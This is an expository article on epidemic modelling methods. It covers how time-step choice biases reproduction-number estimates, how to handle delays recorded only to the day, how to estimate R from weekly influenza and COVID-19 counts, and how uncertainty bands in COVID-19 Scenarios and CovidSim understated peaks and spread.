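A modeller with daily or weekly data also has to decide how often the model updates. This time step need not match the reporting interval. The modeller can run the model in one-hour steps, add up the new infections, and compare each week's total with the reported count. Setting the step equal to the reporting interval is convenient, but it can bias the estimate of R.

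If people in the 14-day example are infectious for two days on average, then in continuous time R = 1 + r/γ = 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.20. The standard error of r is 0.026, so the standard error of R is 0.05.

If the same model is updated once a day, each infectious person infects β others during the day, and a fraction b of the infectious people recover at the end of it. The number of infectious people is multiplied by 1 + β − b each day. Growth of 0.1 per day requires a factor of e^0.1 = 1.105, so β = 0.105 + b. An average case infects β/b people before recovering.

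If recovery happens at a constant rate of 0.5 per day, the chance of recovering within a day is b = 1 − e^(−0.5) = 0.393. This gives β = 0.499 and R = 1.27. This R differs from the continuous answer by 0.07, which is more than the standard error. More data would narrow the interval but leave it centred on the wrong value.

| Calculation, all with growth of 0.1 per day | R |
|---|---|
| Continuous time | 1.20 |
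| Daily step, half of infectious people recover each day | 1.21 |
| Daily step, recovery chance of 0.393 | 1.27 |
| Same daily step, but R reported as β/γ with γ = 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Weekly step, recovery chance of 0.970 | 2.05 |

The bias arises because the daily model lengthens the generation interval. A person infected today cannot infect anyone until tomorrow, and with a recovery chance of 0.393, the average interval is 1/0.393 = 2.5 days instead of 2. Each case must therefore infect more people to produce the same growth. If half the infectious people recover each day, the average interval is 2 days and the bias nearly disappears. The fourth row has a different error, in which the modeller applies the continuous-time formula for R to a β estimated with daily steps, so an outbreak that is clearly growing appears to have an R of 1.

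Weekly reporting raises the standard error of R from 0.05 to 0.06, while a weekly time step moves the estimate from 1.20 to 2.05. An hourly step removes almost all of the bias, and the calculations in the third and fourth rows then give 1.203 and 1.190. The bias is also less serious for slower diseases. With an infectious period of ten days, continuous time gives an R of 2.00 and a daily step gives 2.11, a difference smaller than the standard error of 0.26.

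Gourieroux and Jasiak (2020), in *Analysis of Virus Propagation*, explain more generally why R0 can depend on the time unit in a model with fixed steps. In continuous time, changing the unit from days to weeks multiplies β and γ by the same number, so R0 = β/γ stays the same. But in a simple fixed-step model where recovered people become susceptible again, tomorrow's number infected depends on the square of today's. Applying the rule twice gives a fourth power, so two daily steps are not equivalent to one longer step of the same form. A model that is correct for daily data is therefore wrong for weekly data, and the daily and weekly versions give different values of R0.

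### A test with weekly data

Fintzi and colleagues tested several of these choices together. They used Gillespie's exact method to simulate 1,000 outbreaks in each of three scenarios, then reduced each outbreak to weekly reports with missed cases and negative binomial noise.

| | Ebola | Influenza | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 2,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| R0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Latent period | 10 days | 2 days | 4 days |
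| Infectious period | 7 days | 2.5 days | 10 days |
| Share of infections detected | 50% | 2% | 10% |

They fitted four versions of an SEIR model to the same weekly counts: deterministic equations, their own normal approximation to the stochastic model, tau-leaping with one-hour steps, and tau-leaping with one-day steps. For each version, they checked how often 80% credible intervals contained the true parameter values.

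Their own approximation had good coverage in all three scenarios, though its intervals were slightly too wide. Tau-leaping with one-hour steps did about as well. With one-day steps, its coverage of R0 was poor for influenza, probably because a day is long compared with influenza's generation interval. The deterministic fits' intervals missed the true detection rate too often in every scenario, as they were already known to do for R0. These fits also had larger errors and narrower intervals, even though the fitted model's structure was exactly right except that it left out chance.

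The methods that succeeded and those that failed used the same weekly data, so weekly reporting was not the obstacle. A rough calculation shows why the one-day step could do so much harm. Suppose the modeller knows the influenza growth rate and both periods exactly, converts the rates of leaving each state to daily probabilities in the usual way, and reports β/γ. The resulting R0 is 1.15 instead of 1.3, whereas one-hour steps give 1.29. Fintzi and colleagues estimated the two periods as well, so the size of the error in their fits would be different.

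A typical influenza fit took 170 hours of processor time with one-hour steps and about 9 hours with one-day steps. Their approximation took 3.4 hours, and the deterministic equations took less than four minutes. They recommend the deterministic equations for exploring a model but not for drawing conclusions from it. A modeller who lacks the processor time for one-hour steps can at least halve the step and repeat the fit. If an estimate changes noticeably, it depended on the step size.

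Fintzi and colleagues repeated the test on SIR outbreaks in populations of 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000, drawing new parameter values for each outbreak. The stochastic methods again had coverage close to the stated level, and the deterministic fits had too little. But Fintzi and colleagues' approximation performed much worse when they extended the records to include long tails with few or no cases, because a smooth normal distribution can't represent an outbreak that dies out.

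### Delays recorded only to the day

Coarse dates also affect the delays used in models, such as the time from infection to symptoms or from symptoms to hospital. If a patient's symptoms began on Monday and the patient entered hospital on Wednesday, the recorded delay is two days. The true delay could be anywhere from just over one day, if symptoms began late on Monday and admission was early on Wednesday, to nearly three days, if symptoms began early on Monday and admission was late on Wednesday.

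Statisticians call this double interval censoring, because the start and end times of the delay are both uncertain. It is normal in outbreak data. For example, *Understanding the infection severity and epidemiological characteristics of mpox in the UK* treats both symptom onset and hospital admission as known only to within a day. Of the 3,776 confirmed cases, 2,360 had a date of symptom onset.

If both events are equally likely at any time of day, the true delay behind a record of two days lies between one and three, with two the most likely value. There are three common ways to handle it:

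| Treatment of a recorded two-day delay | Assumed true delay | Effect on the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Take it as exact | 2 days | Standard deviation too large |
| Treat only the second date as uncertain | 2 to 3 days | Mean about half a day too long |
| Treat both dates as uncertain | 1 to 3 days, most likely near 2 | Both about right |

Treating a delay between two daily dates as exact adds about 1/6 to its variance, 1/12 for each date. This hardly matters when the delay has a standard deviation of five days, but it raises a true standard deviation of half a day to 0.65 days. Park, Akhmetzhanov and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating epidemiological delay distributions for infectious diseases*, expect daily dates to cause problems for influenza, whose incubation period is one to two days.

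The half-day error in the second row matters for R. In the 14-day example, an infectious period of 2.5 days instead of 2 would raise R from 1.20 to 1.25, a shift as large as the standard error.

Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, advise modellers to adjust for censoring at both ends every time, even when each event has a single recorded date. They also advise against replacing an interval with its midpoint. The method they recommend treats the exact times as unknowns:

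1. Give each person an unknown time for the first event, equally likely anywhere within its recorded interval, and do the same for the second event.
2. Calculate how probable the resulting delay is under a candidate distribution, such as a gamma or lognormal.
3. If the outbreak is still going on, divide by the probability that the delay would have ended before the data were collected.
4. Estimate the distribution's parameters and all the unknown times together.

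The third step corrects for right truncation, the absence of people with long delays from recent data. In early COVID-19 data, the estimated mean incubation period was 3.49 days without this correction and 4.69 days with it. The correction also raised the estimated quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 days to 14. Daily rounding would cause a much smaller error.

Park and colleagues compared methods on simulated epidemics and on data from the Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone, and found that this method performed best overall. Software has since made the corrections easier to apply. EpiNow2, a package for estimating and forecasting epidemics, can fit delay distributions with both corrections, and the primarycensored package (*Primary event censored distributions*) provides the underlying calculations for use in other models.

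Treating infection times as evenly spread within an interval is still an approximation, because in a growing epidemic more people become infected late in the interval than early in it. At a growth rate of 0.1 per day, the average infection time is about 12 minutes after the midpoint of a one-day interval, which is negligible, but almost ten hours after the midpoint of a one-week interval. Park and colleagues found little bias with daily dates and call for better methods for wider intervals.

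In their Ebola data from Sierra Leone, reporting delays changed over the epidemic by far more than any bias from censoring or truncation. A modeller who handles every date correctly but assumes a fixed delay distribution can still misjudge how many recent cases are missing from the count.

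## Influenza and COVID-19 reported by the week

Influenza usually passes from one person to the next in two to four days, but many health agencies report it only once a week. Daily data on other respiratory diseases have become scarcer. The US National Healthcare Safety Network published daily hospital admissions from early in the COVID-19 pandemic but stopped in May 2024, according to *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski, 2026).

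In the 14-day example, running the model in weekly steps changed R from 1.20 to 2.05, so most methods for weekly data keep a model with daily or shorter steps. They differ in how they connect the model to the weekly totals and in whether their uncertainty intervals account for not knowing what happened within each week.

### The renewal equation

Most of these methods use the renewal equation, which predicts today's cases from earlier ones without tracking who is susceptible or recovered:

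expected cases on day t = R(t) × [I(t−1) × g(1) + I(t−2) × g(2) + …]

Here I(t−s) is the number of cases s days before day t, and g(s) is the share of serial intervals that last s days. A serial interval is the time between the start of symptoms in one person and in someone they infected. It replaces the generation interval because infection dates are rarely known. R(t) is the average number of people each case would infect if conditions on day t lasted.

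Suppose a quarter of serial intervals last one day, half last two and a quarter last three. If there were 40 cases yesterday, 30 two days ago and 20 three days ago, the sum in brackets is 10 + 15 + 5 = 30. If there are 36 cases today, the estimate of R is 36/30 = 1.2.

EpiEstim, a widely used software package, treats each day's count as Poisson and usually assumes that R is constant over a window of several days. Its estimate is close to the number of cases in the window divided by the total of the bracketed sums for those days. The default prior for R has a mean of 5, so that users don't conclude R is below 1 without strong evidence. In effect, the prior adds 1 to the number of cases and 0.2 to the total. With 4 cases and a total of 4, the estimate is 5/4.2 = 1.19 instead of 1. The prior has little effect when there are hundreds of cases.

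The equation assumes that each period's cases were infected by cases from earlier periods, which is usually false when each period is a week. If every serial interval lasts three days, people who fall ill on the first four days of the week, Monday to Thursday, infect people who fall ill in the same week. More than half of the links between cases are therefore between people counted in the same weekly total. Modellers sometimes convert the serial interval to weeks, but this isn't possible when the interval is shorter than a week.

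### Rebuilding daily counts

Nash, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the epidemic reproduction number from temporally aggregated incidence data*, extended EpiEstim to weekly counts by rebuilding a daily series from them. The method has three steps:

1. Spread each week's cases evenly over its seven days.
2. Use the renewal equation to estimate one value of R for each week from this daily series.
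3. Convert each R into a daily growth rate, and redraw the week as an exponential curve with that growth rate, scaled so that the days still add up to the reported total.

The second and third steps then repeat, ten times by default. After that, EpiEstim estimates R from the rebuilt series in the usual way.

Suppose weekly totals have been doubling for some time, with 70 cases last week and 140 this week, and every serial interval lasts three days. The first step spreads the cases evenly, giving 10 a day last week and 20 a day this week. The possible sources of this week's cases are the 3 × 10 + 4 × 20 = 110 people who fell ill between last Friday and this Thursday. Ignoring the prior, the first estimate of R is therefore 140/110 = 1.27. This implies growth of about 8% a day, which moves cases towards the end of each week. With fewer cases early in the week, the next two estimates are 1.33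 and 1.34. The estimates settle at 1.35, the correct value for a weekly doubling (2^(3/7)). This week's rebuilt daily counts rise from about 15 on Monday to 26 on Sunday.

The method works for other reporting intervals as well. EpiEstim also accepts repeating patterns, such as reports three times a week.

### Agreement with the original daily data

To test the method, Nash and colleagues added up real daily counts by week, reconstructed daily counts from the weekly totals, and compared the estimates from the real and reconstructed data. The influenza data covered five weeks of clinic visits by US military personnel in the winter of 2009–10. The COVID-19 data covered nearly two years of cases and deaths in the United Kingdom. The table gives the squared correlation between the two sets of estimates, and how often both sets gave the same classification of the epidemic as growing, shrinking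 or uncertain.

| Data | Squared correlation, weekly windows | Same answer, weekly windows | Squared correlation, single days | Same answer, single days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 0.91 | 82% | 0.13 | 44% |
| COVID-19 cases | 0.98 | 95% | 0.67 | 74% |
| COVID-19 deaths | 0.98 | 93% | 0.80 | 86% |

Weekly totals and daily counts gave almost the same results for R averaged over a week. The influenza figure of 0.91 is less reliable than the other two because it comes from 22 overlapping windows that together cover only four separate weeks.

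The poor agreement for single days may come from swings in the original daily counts rather than a fault in the rebuilt data. Influenza visits fell at weekends and on two public holidays, then jumped, typically on Mondays, and the single-day estimates from the original data jumped with them. Deaths, which Nash and colleagues counted by the date of death, had a much weaker weekly pattern, and their single-day estimates agreed best.

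### Why weekly totals can beat daily ones

Suppose 100 people fall ill every day, so R is 1, but clinics report half of Saturday's and Sunday's cases on Monday. The daily counts are then 200 on Monday, 100 from Tuesday to Friday, and 50 on each weekend day. With a three-day serial interval, the single-day estimate of R is 2 from Monday to Wednesday, 0.5 on Thursday, 1 on Friday, and 0.5 on Saturday and Sunday. The weekly total is always 700, which correctly gives an R of 1.

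A seven-day window over the daily counts also gives 1 here, because it always contains one of each weekday. But the errors don't cancel when the epidemic is growing. If cases double every week and the reporting pattern stays the same, the true value is 1.35, but the seven-day estimate varies between about 1.22 and 1.49 depending on the day the window ends. Nash and colleagues found the same problem when they added weekend effects to simulated epidemics. Estimates from daily counts were distorted whatever the length of the window, while estimates from rebuilt counts were closer to the truth. They describe their weekend effect as quite extreme, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

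Weekly totals hide changes within the week. If a lockdown cuts transmission in the middle of a reporting week, the rebuilt series spreads the fall over the whole week. R then appears to start falling on the first day of that week, so someone using the estimate to judge the lockdown could wrongly conclude that transmission was falling before it began. The rebuilt series can also jump between weeks, so Nash and colleagues recommend estimating R over windows at least as long as the reporting interval.

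Some studies use a simpler method that blurs changes further. *Influenza A/H3N2 epidemiology in England during the 2025 to 2026 season* divides weekly counts evenly among the days, smooths them with a 14-day rolling mean, and estimates R over 14-day windows. This should do little harm while growth is steady, but it would spread a sudden change in R over several weeks.

### Does the interval include the rebuilding?

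EpiEstim treats the rebuilt daily counts as observed data. Its interval for R comes from a gamma distribution whose standard deviation, as a share of the mean, is 1/√(1 + number of cases in the window). With 140 cases, that is 8.4%. A rebuilt week keeps the original total, so its interval has the same relative width however the cases actually fell within the week.

Nash and colleagues report that the widths of the intervals from rebuilt and original data agreed closely, with squared correlations of 0.93 for influenza and 0.99 for COVID-19 cases. For weekly windows, the formula nearly guarantees this agreement whether or not the intervals have the right coverage, so it is only weak evidence that they do.

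The doubling example shows roughly how much uncertainty the interval leaves out. The rebuilt series contains 104 possible sources for this week's 140 cases. If each case had fallen on its day independently, with the probabilities implied by the exponential curve, that number would vary by about 7, or 7%. The interval treats the number as exact, so it omits this variation, which is nearly as large as the 8.4% it includes. The two errors are related, so simply combining them wouldn't give the correct width. In real data, serial intervals vary from person to person, which smooths out some of the variation.

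Nash and colleagues acknowledge that using a single rebuilt series could understate the uncertainty. They saw no substantial sign of a problem in their simulations, where the 95% intervals contained the true R "the majority of the time", but that is a much weaker standard than containing it 95% of the time. They also generated the epidemics from a Poisson model like the one EpiEstim assumes, so they did not test how the intervals perform with overdispersed counts.

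Overdispersion may well be the larger problem. Goldwasser and colleagues fitted smooth curves with weekday effects to daily US influenza admissions, and 15–20% of days fell outside the 95% band of a Poisson model. When they set the variance to 2.5 times the mean, about the expected 5% of days fell outside the band. With independent noise of that size, an interval for R based on Poisson counts would need to be roughly 1.6 (√2.5) times as wide. Daily data would not fix this, because EpiEstim also assumes that daily counts are Poisson.

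The same doubt applies to forecasts. In *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*, Nash, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used data from 13 US states that reported cases mostly daily from March 2020 to February 2022. The vast majority of states had stopped daily reporting by March 2022. They made four-week forecasts from the original daily counts and from reconstructed ones, then compared both with the weekly cases that followed, using a score that measures the distance between the whole forecast distribution and the outcome.

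The two sets of forecasts scored about equally well in most phases of the pandemic. Forecasts from the original daily counts scored slightly better from March to May 2020, which fits the earlier finding that daily counts help most when the record is short. The similar scores show only that rebuilding the daily counts made the forecasts little worse. Both sets assumed Poisson counts, which may understate their uncertainty, particularly several weeks ahead, according to the study.

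### Keeping many possible weeks

A modeller can include the uncertainty about what happened within the week by keeping many possible daily series instead of one. Ogi-Gittins and colleagues (2024), in *A simulation-based approach for estimating the time-dependent reproduction number*, do this by simulation. For each week, their method works as follows:

1. Draw a candidate value of R.
2. Simulate the week's cases from the renewal equation, in steps shorter than a day.
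3. Keep the run only if its total equals the reported count.
4. Repeat until there are enough runs. The values of R in those runs form the estimate and its interval.

Two runs with the same weekly total can have very different daily case counts, and the interval for R reflects those differences. The method gave accurate estimates on simulated weekly data. Ogi-Gittins and colleagues then applied it to weekly influenza cases in Wales in 2019–20 and 2022–23, for which the true R is unknown.

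Requiring an exact match treats the weekly count as complete and free of error, so any reporting noise looks like a change in transmission. *Simulation-based inference of the time-dependent reproduction number* (2025) extends the method to allow for unreported cases, but the modeller has to supply information about the level of reporting.

Particle filters, which King and colleagues used for Ebola, copy some simulated epidemics and drop others according to how well they match the data. The match doesn't have to be exact, because the model includes reporting noise. In the weekly version that Steyn and colleagues describe, the simulations move forward one day at a time. Every seventh day, the filter adds up each simulation's expected reports for the week and compares the sum with the reported total to decide which simulations to keep.

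This approach can handle irregular reports. If a holiday delays a report by three days, the filter compares a ten-day sum when the report arrives. It also lets R drift gradually from day to day, so data from neighbouring weeks inform each week's estimate, whereas Ogi-Gittins and colleagues' 2024 method estimates a separate R for each week. Sharing data across weeks helps when counts are low, but it also smooths over sudden changes in R.

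### Three ways to handle weekdays

When daily counts are available, a modeller can sum them by week, model the weekday pattern or ignore it. Steyn and colleagues tried all three on COVID-19 cases in New Zealand from April to early July 2024, when reports clearly dropped at weekends. The weekday model estimates a relative reporting rate for each day of the week. The table shows the estimated reporting noise beyond Poisson variation, as a percentage of the expected count, and the share of reported counts inside the 95% intervals.

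| Treatment | Extra reporting noise | Reported counts inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday pattern modelled | 10% | 96.9% of daily counts |
| Daily counts summed by week | 9% | 100% of 14 weekly counts |
| Weekday pattern ignored | 27% | 100% of daily counts |

These intervals are for reported cases, not for R, and they cover the same data that Steyn and colleagues used to fit the models. All three approaches gave similar estimates of R.

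A 95% interval that never misses over a long record is too wide and can hide a real change in the epidemic. With about a hundred daily counts, independent misses and a true coverage of 95%, the chance of no misses would be about 0.6%. The model that ignored weekdays had no misses, so its intervals were too wide. On a day with 100 expected cases, its noise estimate implies a standard deviation of about 29, compared with 14 for the weekday model.

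The excess width probably comes from treating a regular weekly pattern as random noise. The pattern widens the 95% band but rarely produces a count outside it. For example, if reports are equally low on Saturday and Sunday and equally high on the other five days, the weekend counts are only 1.6 standard deviations below the average, while the band extends to nearly two.

For the weekly totals, 100% coverage is much weaker evidence of a fault, because intervals with exactly 95% coverage would contain all 14 counts about half the time. The extra noise is also poorly known because there are so few counts, and its 95% credible interval runs from about 3% to 19%.

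Steyn and colleagues also projected cases four weeks ahead, and every later count fell inside all three models' 95% intervals. They conclude that even the weekday model's intervals were too wide, and suggest that letting R vary freely is part of the reason. Real reproduction numbers may tend to return towards an average.

The weekday model uses daily data most fully, but only if the weekday reporting pattern is stable. In the 13 US states, reports were generally lowest on Sundays and Mondays, but during the Omicron wave they were lowest on Saturdays. In a model with fixed weekday rates, part of such a shift would wrongly appear as noise or a change in transmission. Summing by week avoids most of this problem.

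### Nearly the same curve from weekly data

Goldwasser and colleagues' method, ConvRt, first estimates a smooth curve of daily infections, allowing for the delay between infection and report, and then fits a smooth curve for R. It doesn't rebuild reported cases or use a prior. For weekly data, it adds up the expected daily reports in each week and compares the sum with the weekly total. This version leaves out the weekday effects because each weekly total includes every weekday.

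The method was tested on a simulated influenza season, where the true R was known. Looking back over the whole season, the estimates and 95% intervals from weekly data were almost identical to those from daily data. This fits the earlier result that weekly sums lose little information about growth over a long record.

The comparison used one simulated season, so it doesn't show how often the weekly intervals would contain the true R over many epidemics. The estimates also depend heavily on the assumption that R changes smoothly. ConvRt's curve can change its curvature every five days, so it has more adjustable parts than there are weekly counts. The counts alone can't determine the curve, so the method also penalizes sharp bends. If R changed abruptly in the middle of a week, weekly data could give a smooth curve with a narrow interval around the wrong values. Even with daily data, the method's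 intervals failed to cover sudden jumps. The intervals also ignore uncertainty in the estimated infections, the reporting delay and the generation interval, which Goldwasser and colleagues say may understate the true uncertainty.

R is harder to estimate for the most recent week, because many people infected that week do not yet appear in the counts. Goldwasser and colleagues show one such estimate from weekly data, for 28 January of the simulated season. With little smoothing at the end of the curve, the method extended a recent rise and overshot the true R by about 0.05. It correctly put R just below 1 with the heavier smoothing that an automatic check selected, but a single date cannot establish how reliable that check is. All the paper's tests also used finalised counts, whereas a health agency working in real time would have incomplete figures for the latest days.

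## COVID-19 Scenarios and CovidSim: what the shaded band left out

In March 2020, few places had enough reliable COVID-19 counts to estimate R precisely by any method. Governments and hospitals needed projections anyway, so modellers had to assume plausible values for many quantities they couldn't estimate. Two tools handled this uncertainty in opposite ways. COVID-19 Scenarios, a public web simulator from Richard Neher's group at the University of Basel, ran deterministic equations and drew its bands by varying a few inputs. CovidSim, the Imperial College London model that helped change British policy, was stochastic, but its first COVID-19 results came without ranges for most of its inputs.

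### A band from ten runs

COVID-19 Scenarios went online on 9 March 2020 and averaged about 8,000 page loads a day that spring. A user picked a country or region, adjusted the assumptions, and within a second saw projected cases, hospital demand and deaths. The tool ran an SEIR model with age groups and extra states for hospital and intensive care. The developers' guide, *Models of COVID-19 outbreak trajectories and hospital demand*, describes the tool as a way to explore how an outbreak might strain a health system, and warns that the starting case numbers are often rough estimates.

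An early version of the code included Poisson random draws, which the developers removed. They later let users enter a range for R0 and for the effect of each intervention. The program picked ten random combinations from those ranges (users could ask for more), solved the equations for each, and shaded the area between the 20th and 80th percentiles. All other inputs stayed fixed, including the severity of the disease at each age, so the band for deaths did not reflect uncertainty about how deadly the virus was.

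Nicholas Noll, one of the developers, debated the change in public with a contributor named John. Noll wanted to add ranges for the inputs urgently because more people were using the tool, and he thought chance mattered less for the time being. John replied that chance might matter more than the parameters. Social networks are uneven, and an epidemic that depends on a few highly connected people can look quite different from a smooth curve. Noll agreed about the networks but argued that a model would need geography and social structure to get that randomness right, and that adding Poisson noise to the equations would produce the wrong statistics.

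John accepted that Poisson noise matched real data poorly and wanted a stochastic model with more variation. He also worried that people might assume a model with error bars already included chance, and treat the upper edge of the band as the worst case. A single curve doesn't lead people to make that mistake, though he admitted that they could misread it in other ways.

Noll's priorities were reasonable for a country with an established epidemic. Suppose 1,000 people are infectious, R0 is 2.5 and the infectious period averages five days. In the SIR model, chance makes prevalence two weeks later uncertain by about 5%, whereas raising R0 by 5% increases projected prevalence by 42%. For a small region with 44 infectious people, the uncertainty from chance is 23%, which is too much to ignore.

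He was also right that Poisson draws would give the wrong amount of randomness. In the earlier example with 44 initial cases, superspreading as strong as in SARS doubled the eventual uncertainty from chance. But removing the draws doesn't solve this, because it sets that uncertainty to zero.

John's worry about worst cases was justified even if chance is ignored. On any given day, two of the ten runs lie above the 80th percentile. That percentile is also a rough estimate, because the eighth-lowest of ten random draws can easily fall anywhere from the 44th to the 93rd percentile of the full distribution. Someone later asked in the same discussion what the upper and lower bounds represented, so the display evidently hadn't made that clear.

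### When the "median" crossed the upper bound

In August 2020 the user mhamilton-avenir (2020) reported in *Median curve and bounds* that, in a run for Tanzania with default settings, the line labelled "median" rose slightly above the upper bound for the number of people infectious. This happened only at the peak, but in almost all of about 100 scenarios for several African countries. Cumulative deaths always stayed well inside their band.

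Neher explained that the central line was a separate run of the equations with average parameters, not a median. The developers had chosen this approach so that the line would be the same each time. The program calculated the bounds independently for each quantity and each day. Neher conceded that "median" was probably the wrong name.

Three invented runs show how such a line can cross the bound. In each run, the number of hospital patients peaks at 1,000, but on a different day. The band uses linear interpolation between the three values.

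| Day | Run A | Run B | Run C | Daily median | 20th–80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 52–280 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 400 | 220–760 |
| 40 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 | 400 | 400–760 |
| 50 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 | 220–760 |
| 60 | 20 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 52–280 |

Run B represents the run with average parameters. On day 40 it reaches 1,000, but the upper bound is only 760 because the other two runs are at 400 that day. Each run rises above the band at its peak.

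An 800-bed hospital runs out of beds in all three runs, yet a manager who looked at this band would conclude that there was probably enough room. The band correctly shows how many patients to expect on a given day, but it can't show how high a run gets on whatever day it peaks.

The daily figures also give misleading totals. Adding up the five medians gives 1,400 patient-days, although the runs total 1,920, 2,000 and 1,920. Adding up the bounds gives a range of 944 to 2,840, which is far too wide for the total, even though the same band understates the peak.

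Uncertainty in R0 can separate the peaks even without chance. By the earlier formula, ln N/r, an outbreak that starts from one case in a city of a million, with a five-day infectious period, peaks after roughly 69 days if R0 is 2 and 35 days if it is 3. A user who entered that range would see deterministic runs peak about a month apart. Cumulative deaths cause less trouble because they never fall, so an early run doesn't drop below the others just because it has passed its peak.

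### Bands made from whole curves

Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* that this is a general problem. Forecasters often simulate an epidemic with many plausible combinations of parameters, then summarise the resulting curves separately for each day. Juul and colleagues conclude that such summaries systematically leave out critical information and make the extremes look milder than they are.

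Juul and colleagues recommend ranking whole curves instead of daily values. Their version of a box plot shades the area occupied by the most central curves. One way to find those curves is to:

1. pick a few curves at random and mark the area between the highest and lowest of them on each day
2. give a point to every curve that stays inside that area throughout
3. repeat this many times and rank the curves by their points
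4. shade everything between the highest and lowest of the top-ranked half.

Because the band contains complete curves, it reaches as high as their peaks. In the example above, a band around any two of the three runs would reach 1,000. But a band around all three would stay high from day 30 to day 50, even though no single run stays near its peak for long, so it needs some individual curves drawn on top. A band around the central half also leaves out the most extreme curves. A planner who wants to know the chance of running out of beds should count the runs that exceed capacity.

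McCabe and colleagues, including Neil Ferguson of the CovidSim group, think whole-curve rankings can be hard for non-specialists to interpret. They prefer to plot the quantities that matter for a decision, such as the size and date of each run's first peak, or when intensive care fills up and for how long. In their comparison of two policies, more runs exceeded capacity under reactive restrictions than under scheduled ones, but the shortages were generally shorter. Reporting only the percentage of runs over capacity would make the reactive policy look worse than it was.

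Another option is to line up the curves before averaging them. *Estimating Consensus Epidemic Trajectories via a Constrained Power Fréchet Mean* (2026) tests one such method on simulated SEIR epidemics. The ordinary daily mean and median were too low and had several false peaks, while the new method gave one peak of plausible size and date. The resulting curve is useful for showing a typical epidemic, but it can't replace an interval.

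All these methods require the original runs, because daily percentiles can't be turned back into curves. The European COVID-19 Scenario Hub, which collected projections from several modelling teams, switched from percentiles to complete runs in mid-2022. In *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) used 5,920 of those runs for Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain, and found that 10% had a higher cumulative total than the preceding year. They couldn't have meaningfully worked out that share, or the size and timing of peaks, from the percentiles.

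### CovidSim and its 940 inputs

CovidSim simulates individual people, placing them on a map with realistic population densities and assigning them to households, schools, universities and workplaces. It uses random draws to determine who infects whom. According to the Science Museum Group, Peter Coveney, a computational scientist at University College London, said people regarded it as the most sophisticated model available. Imperial used it for Report 9, the March 2020 study that helped move the British government towards suppressing the virus.

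The random draws don't change the inputs, so a latent period set to 4.59 days stays the same in every run. Report 9 compared several values of R0 and several policies, but gave a single projected death toll for each combination.

Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, measured the uncertainty that the shaded band left out. CovidSim had 940 input values, but many, such as those for vaccination, had no role in a COVID-19 simulation. With advice from the Imperial team, they tested 60 and kept 19 for the final analysis. They gave each a range based on data or expert opinion and treated every value in the range as equally likely.

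Trying three values of each input in every combination would take 3^19 runs, or more than a billion. Edeling and colleagues needed 3,000 per scenario, which they ran on a supercomputer. Their method started with one central value for each input and fitted a polynomial that predicted CovidSim's output. It then tried new values for individual inputs and combinations of inputs, and added runs where the polynomial's predictions were worst. Inputs that hardly affected deaths got few extra runs.

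The two scenarios used the same measures: closing schools and universities, isolating cases, quarantining households and general social distancing. In both, the closures and social distancing started when weekly intensive care admissions passed one threshold and stopped when admissions fell below another.

| | Strict scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly admissions that start and stop restrictions | 60 and 15 | 400 and 300 |
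| Average coefficient of variation of the inputs | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Average coefficient of variation of projected deaths | 61% | 39% |
| Amplification | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Share of variance from the top three inputs | about 50% | about 67% |

In the strict scenario, Report 9 projected 8,700 deaths. A newer version of the program gave 9,500 with the same inputs, and the average over the uncertain inputs was almost double that. The distribution had a long upper tail, with a small chance that deaths would reach five or six times the Report 9 figure. In both scenarios, the original projection was near the lower end of the 68% interval, so roughly five-sixths of the distribution lay above it.

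Timing was just as uncertain. In the looser scenario, a run with the standard inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days. With other plausible inputs, a run under the same policy could reach that total in under 200 days.

### Which inputs mattered

Edeling and colleagues calculated Sobol indices to find the source of the spread in predicted deaths, and found that three inputs dominated. An input's first-order index is the share of the variance in deaths that comes from varying that input alone.

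| Input | Value in Report 9 | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Contact in the wider community during social distancing, relative to normal | 0.25 | 0.15–0.35 |
| Delay before a case isolates | 1 day | 0.5–3.5 days |
| Latent period | 4.59 days | 3–6 days |

The latent period mattered most at the start, but only briefly. The other two inputs depend on behaviour and policy, and CWI (2021), the Dutch research institute where Edeling worked, points out that governments can influence them. Part of the band therefore reflects choices nobody had yet made. Faster testing, for instance, could shorten the delay before isolation and lower the whole projection.

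The results also depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Report 9 assumed a one-day delay before isolation, but the tested range ran from half a day to three and a half days, with an average of two. The average run therefore isolated people later than Report 9 assumed, which probably explains part of the increase in deaths. In a summary for a general audience, Edeling and Crommelin describe the inputs as varying within 20% of their standard values, but the range for this delay was much wider.

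The threefold amplification that attracted attention is the relative spread of the output divided by the average relative spread of a single input. Because the output combines many inputs, this ratio isn't a sign that the code was unusually unstable. If deaths were the product of eight independent inputs, each with a coefficient of variation of 19.5%, the amplification would also be about 3. Adding an unimportant input with a narrow range would raise the ratio without changing the projection.

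In an extra scenario in the study, with different thresholds, restrictions kept switching on and off, and the reproduction number in a single run repeatedly jumped up and down. The 95% band ran from about 0.7 to 2.0, but because the runs switched at different times, the daily mean was almost flat at 1 after the early phase. Anyone who saw only the mean would picture a stable epidemic instead of repeated lockdowns.

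### Chance in one tool, inputs in the other

Edeling and colleagues also tested the effect of chance separately. They ran CovidSim 81 times with the strict scenario's inputs fixed, changing only the random seeds, the starting numbers for its random draws. Projected deaths varied much less than when they changed the 19 inputs. They suggested that the large number of infections had reduced the effect of chance, and warned that chance could matter much more for a disease with few cases. They kept the seeds fixed in the main analysis, so their wide bands don't include process noise either.

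| Projection | Chance in transmission | Uncertainty in the inputs |
|---|---|---|
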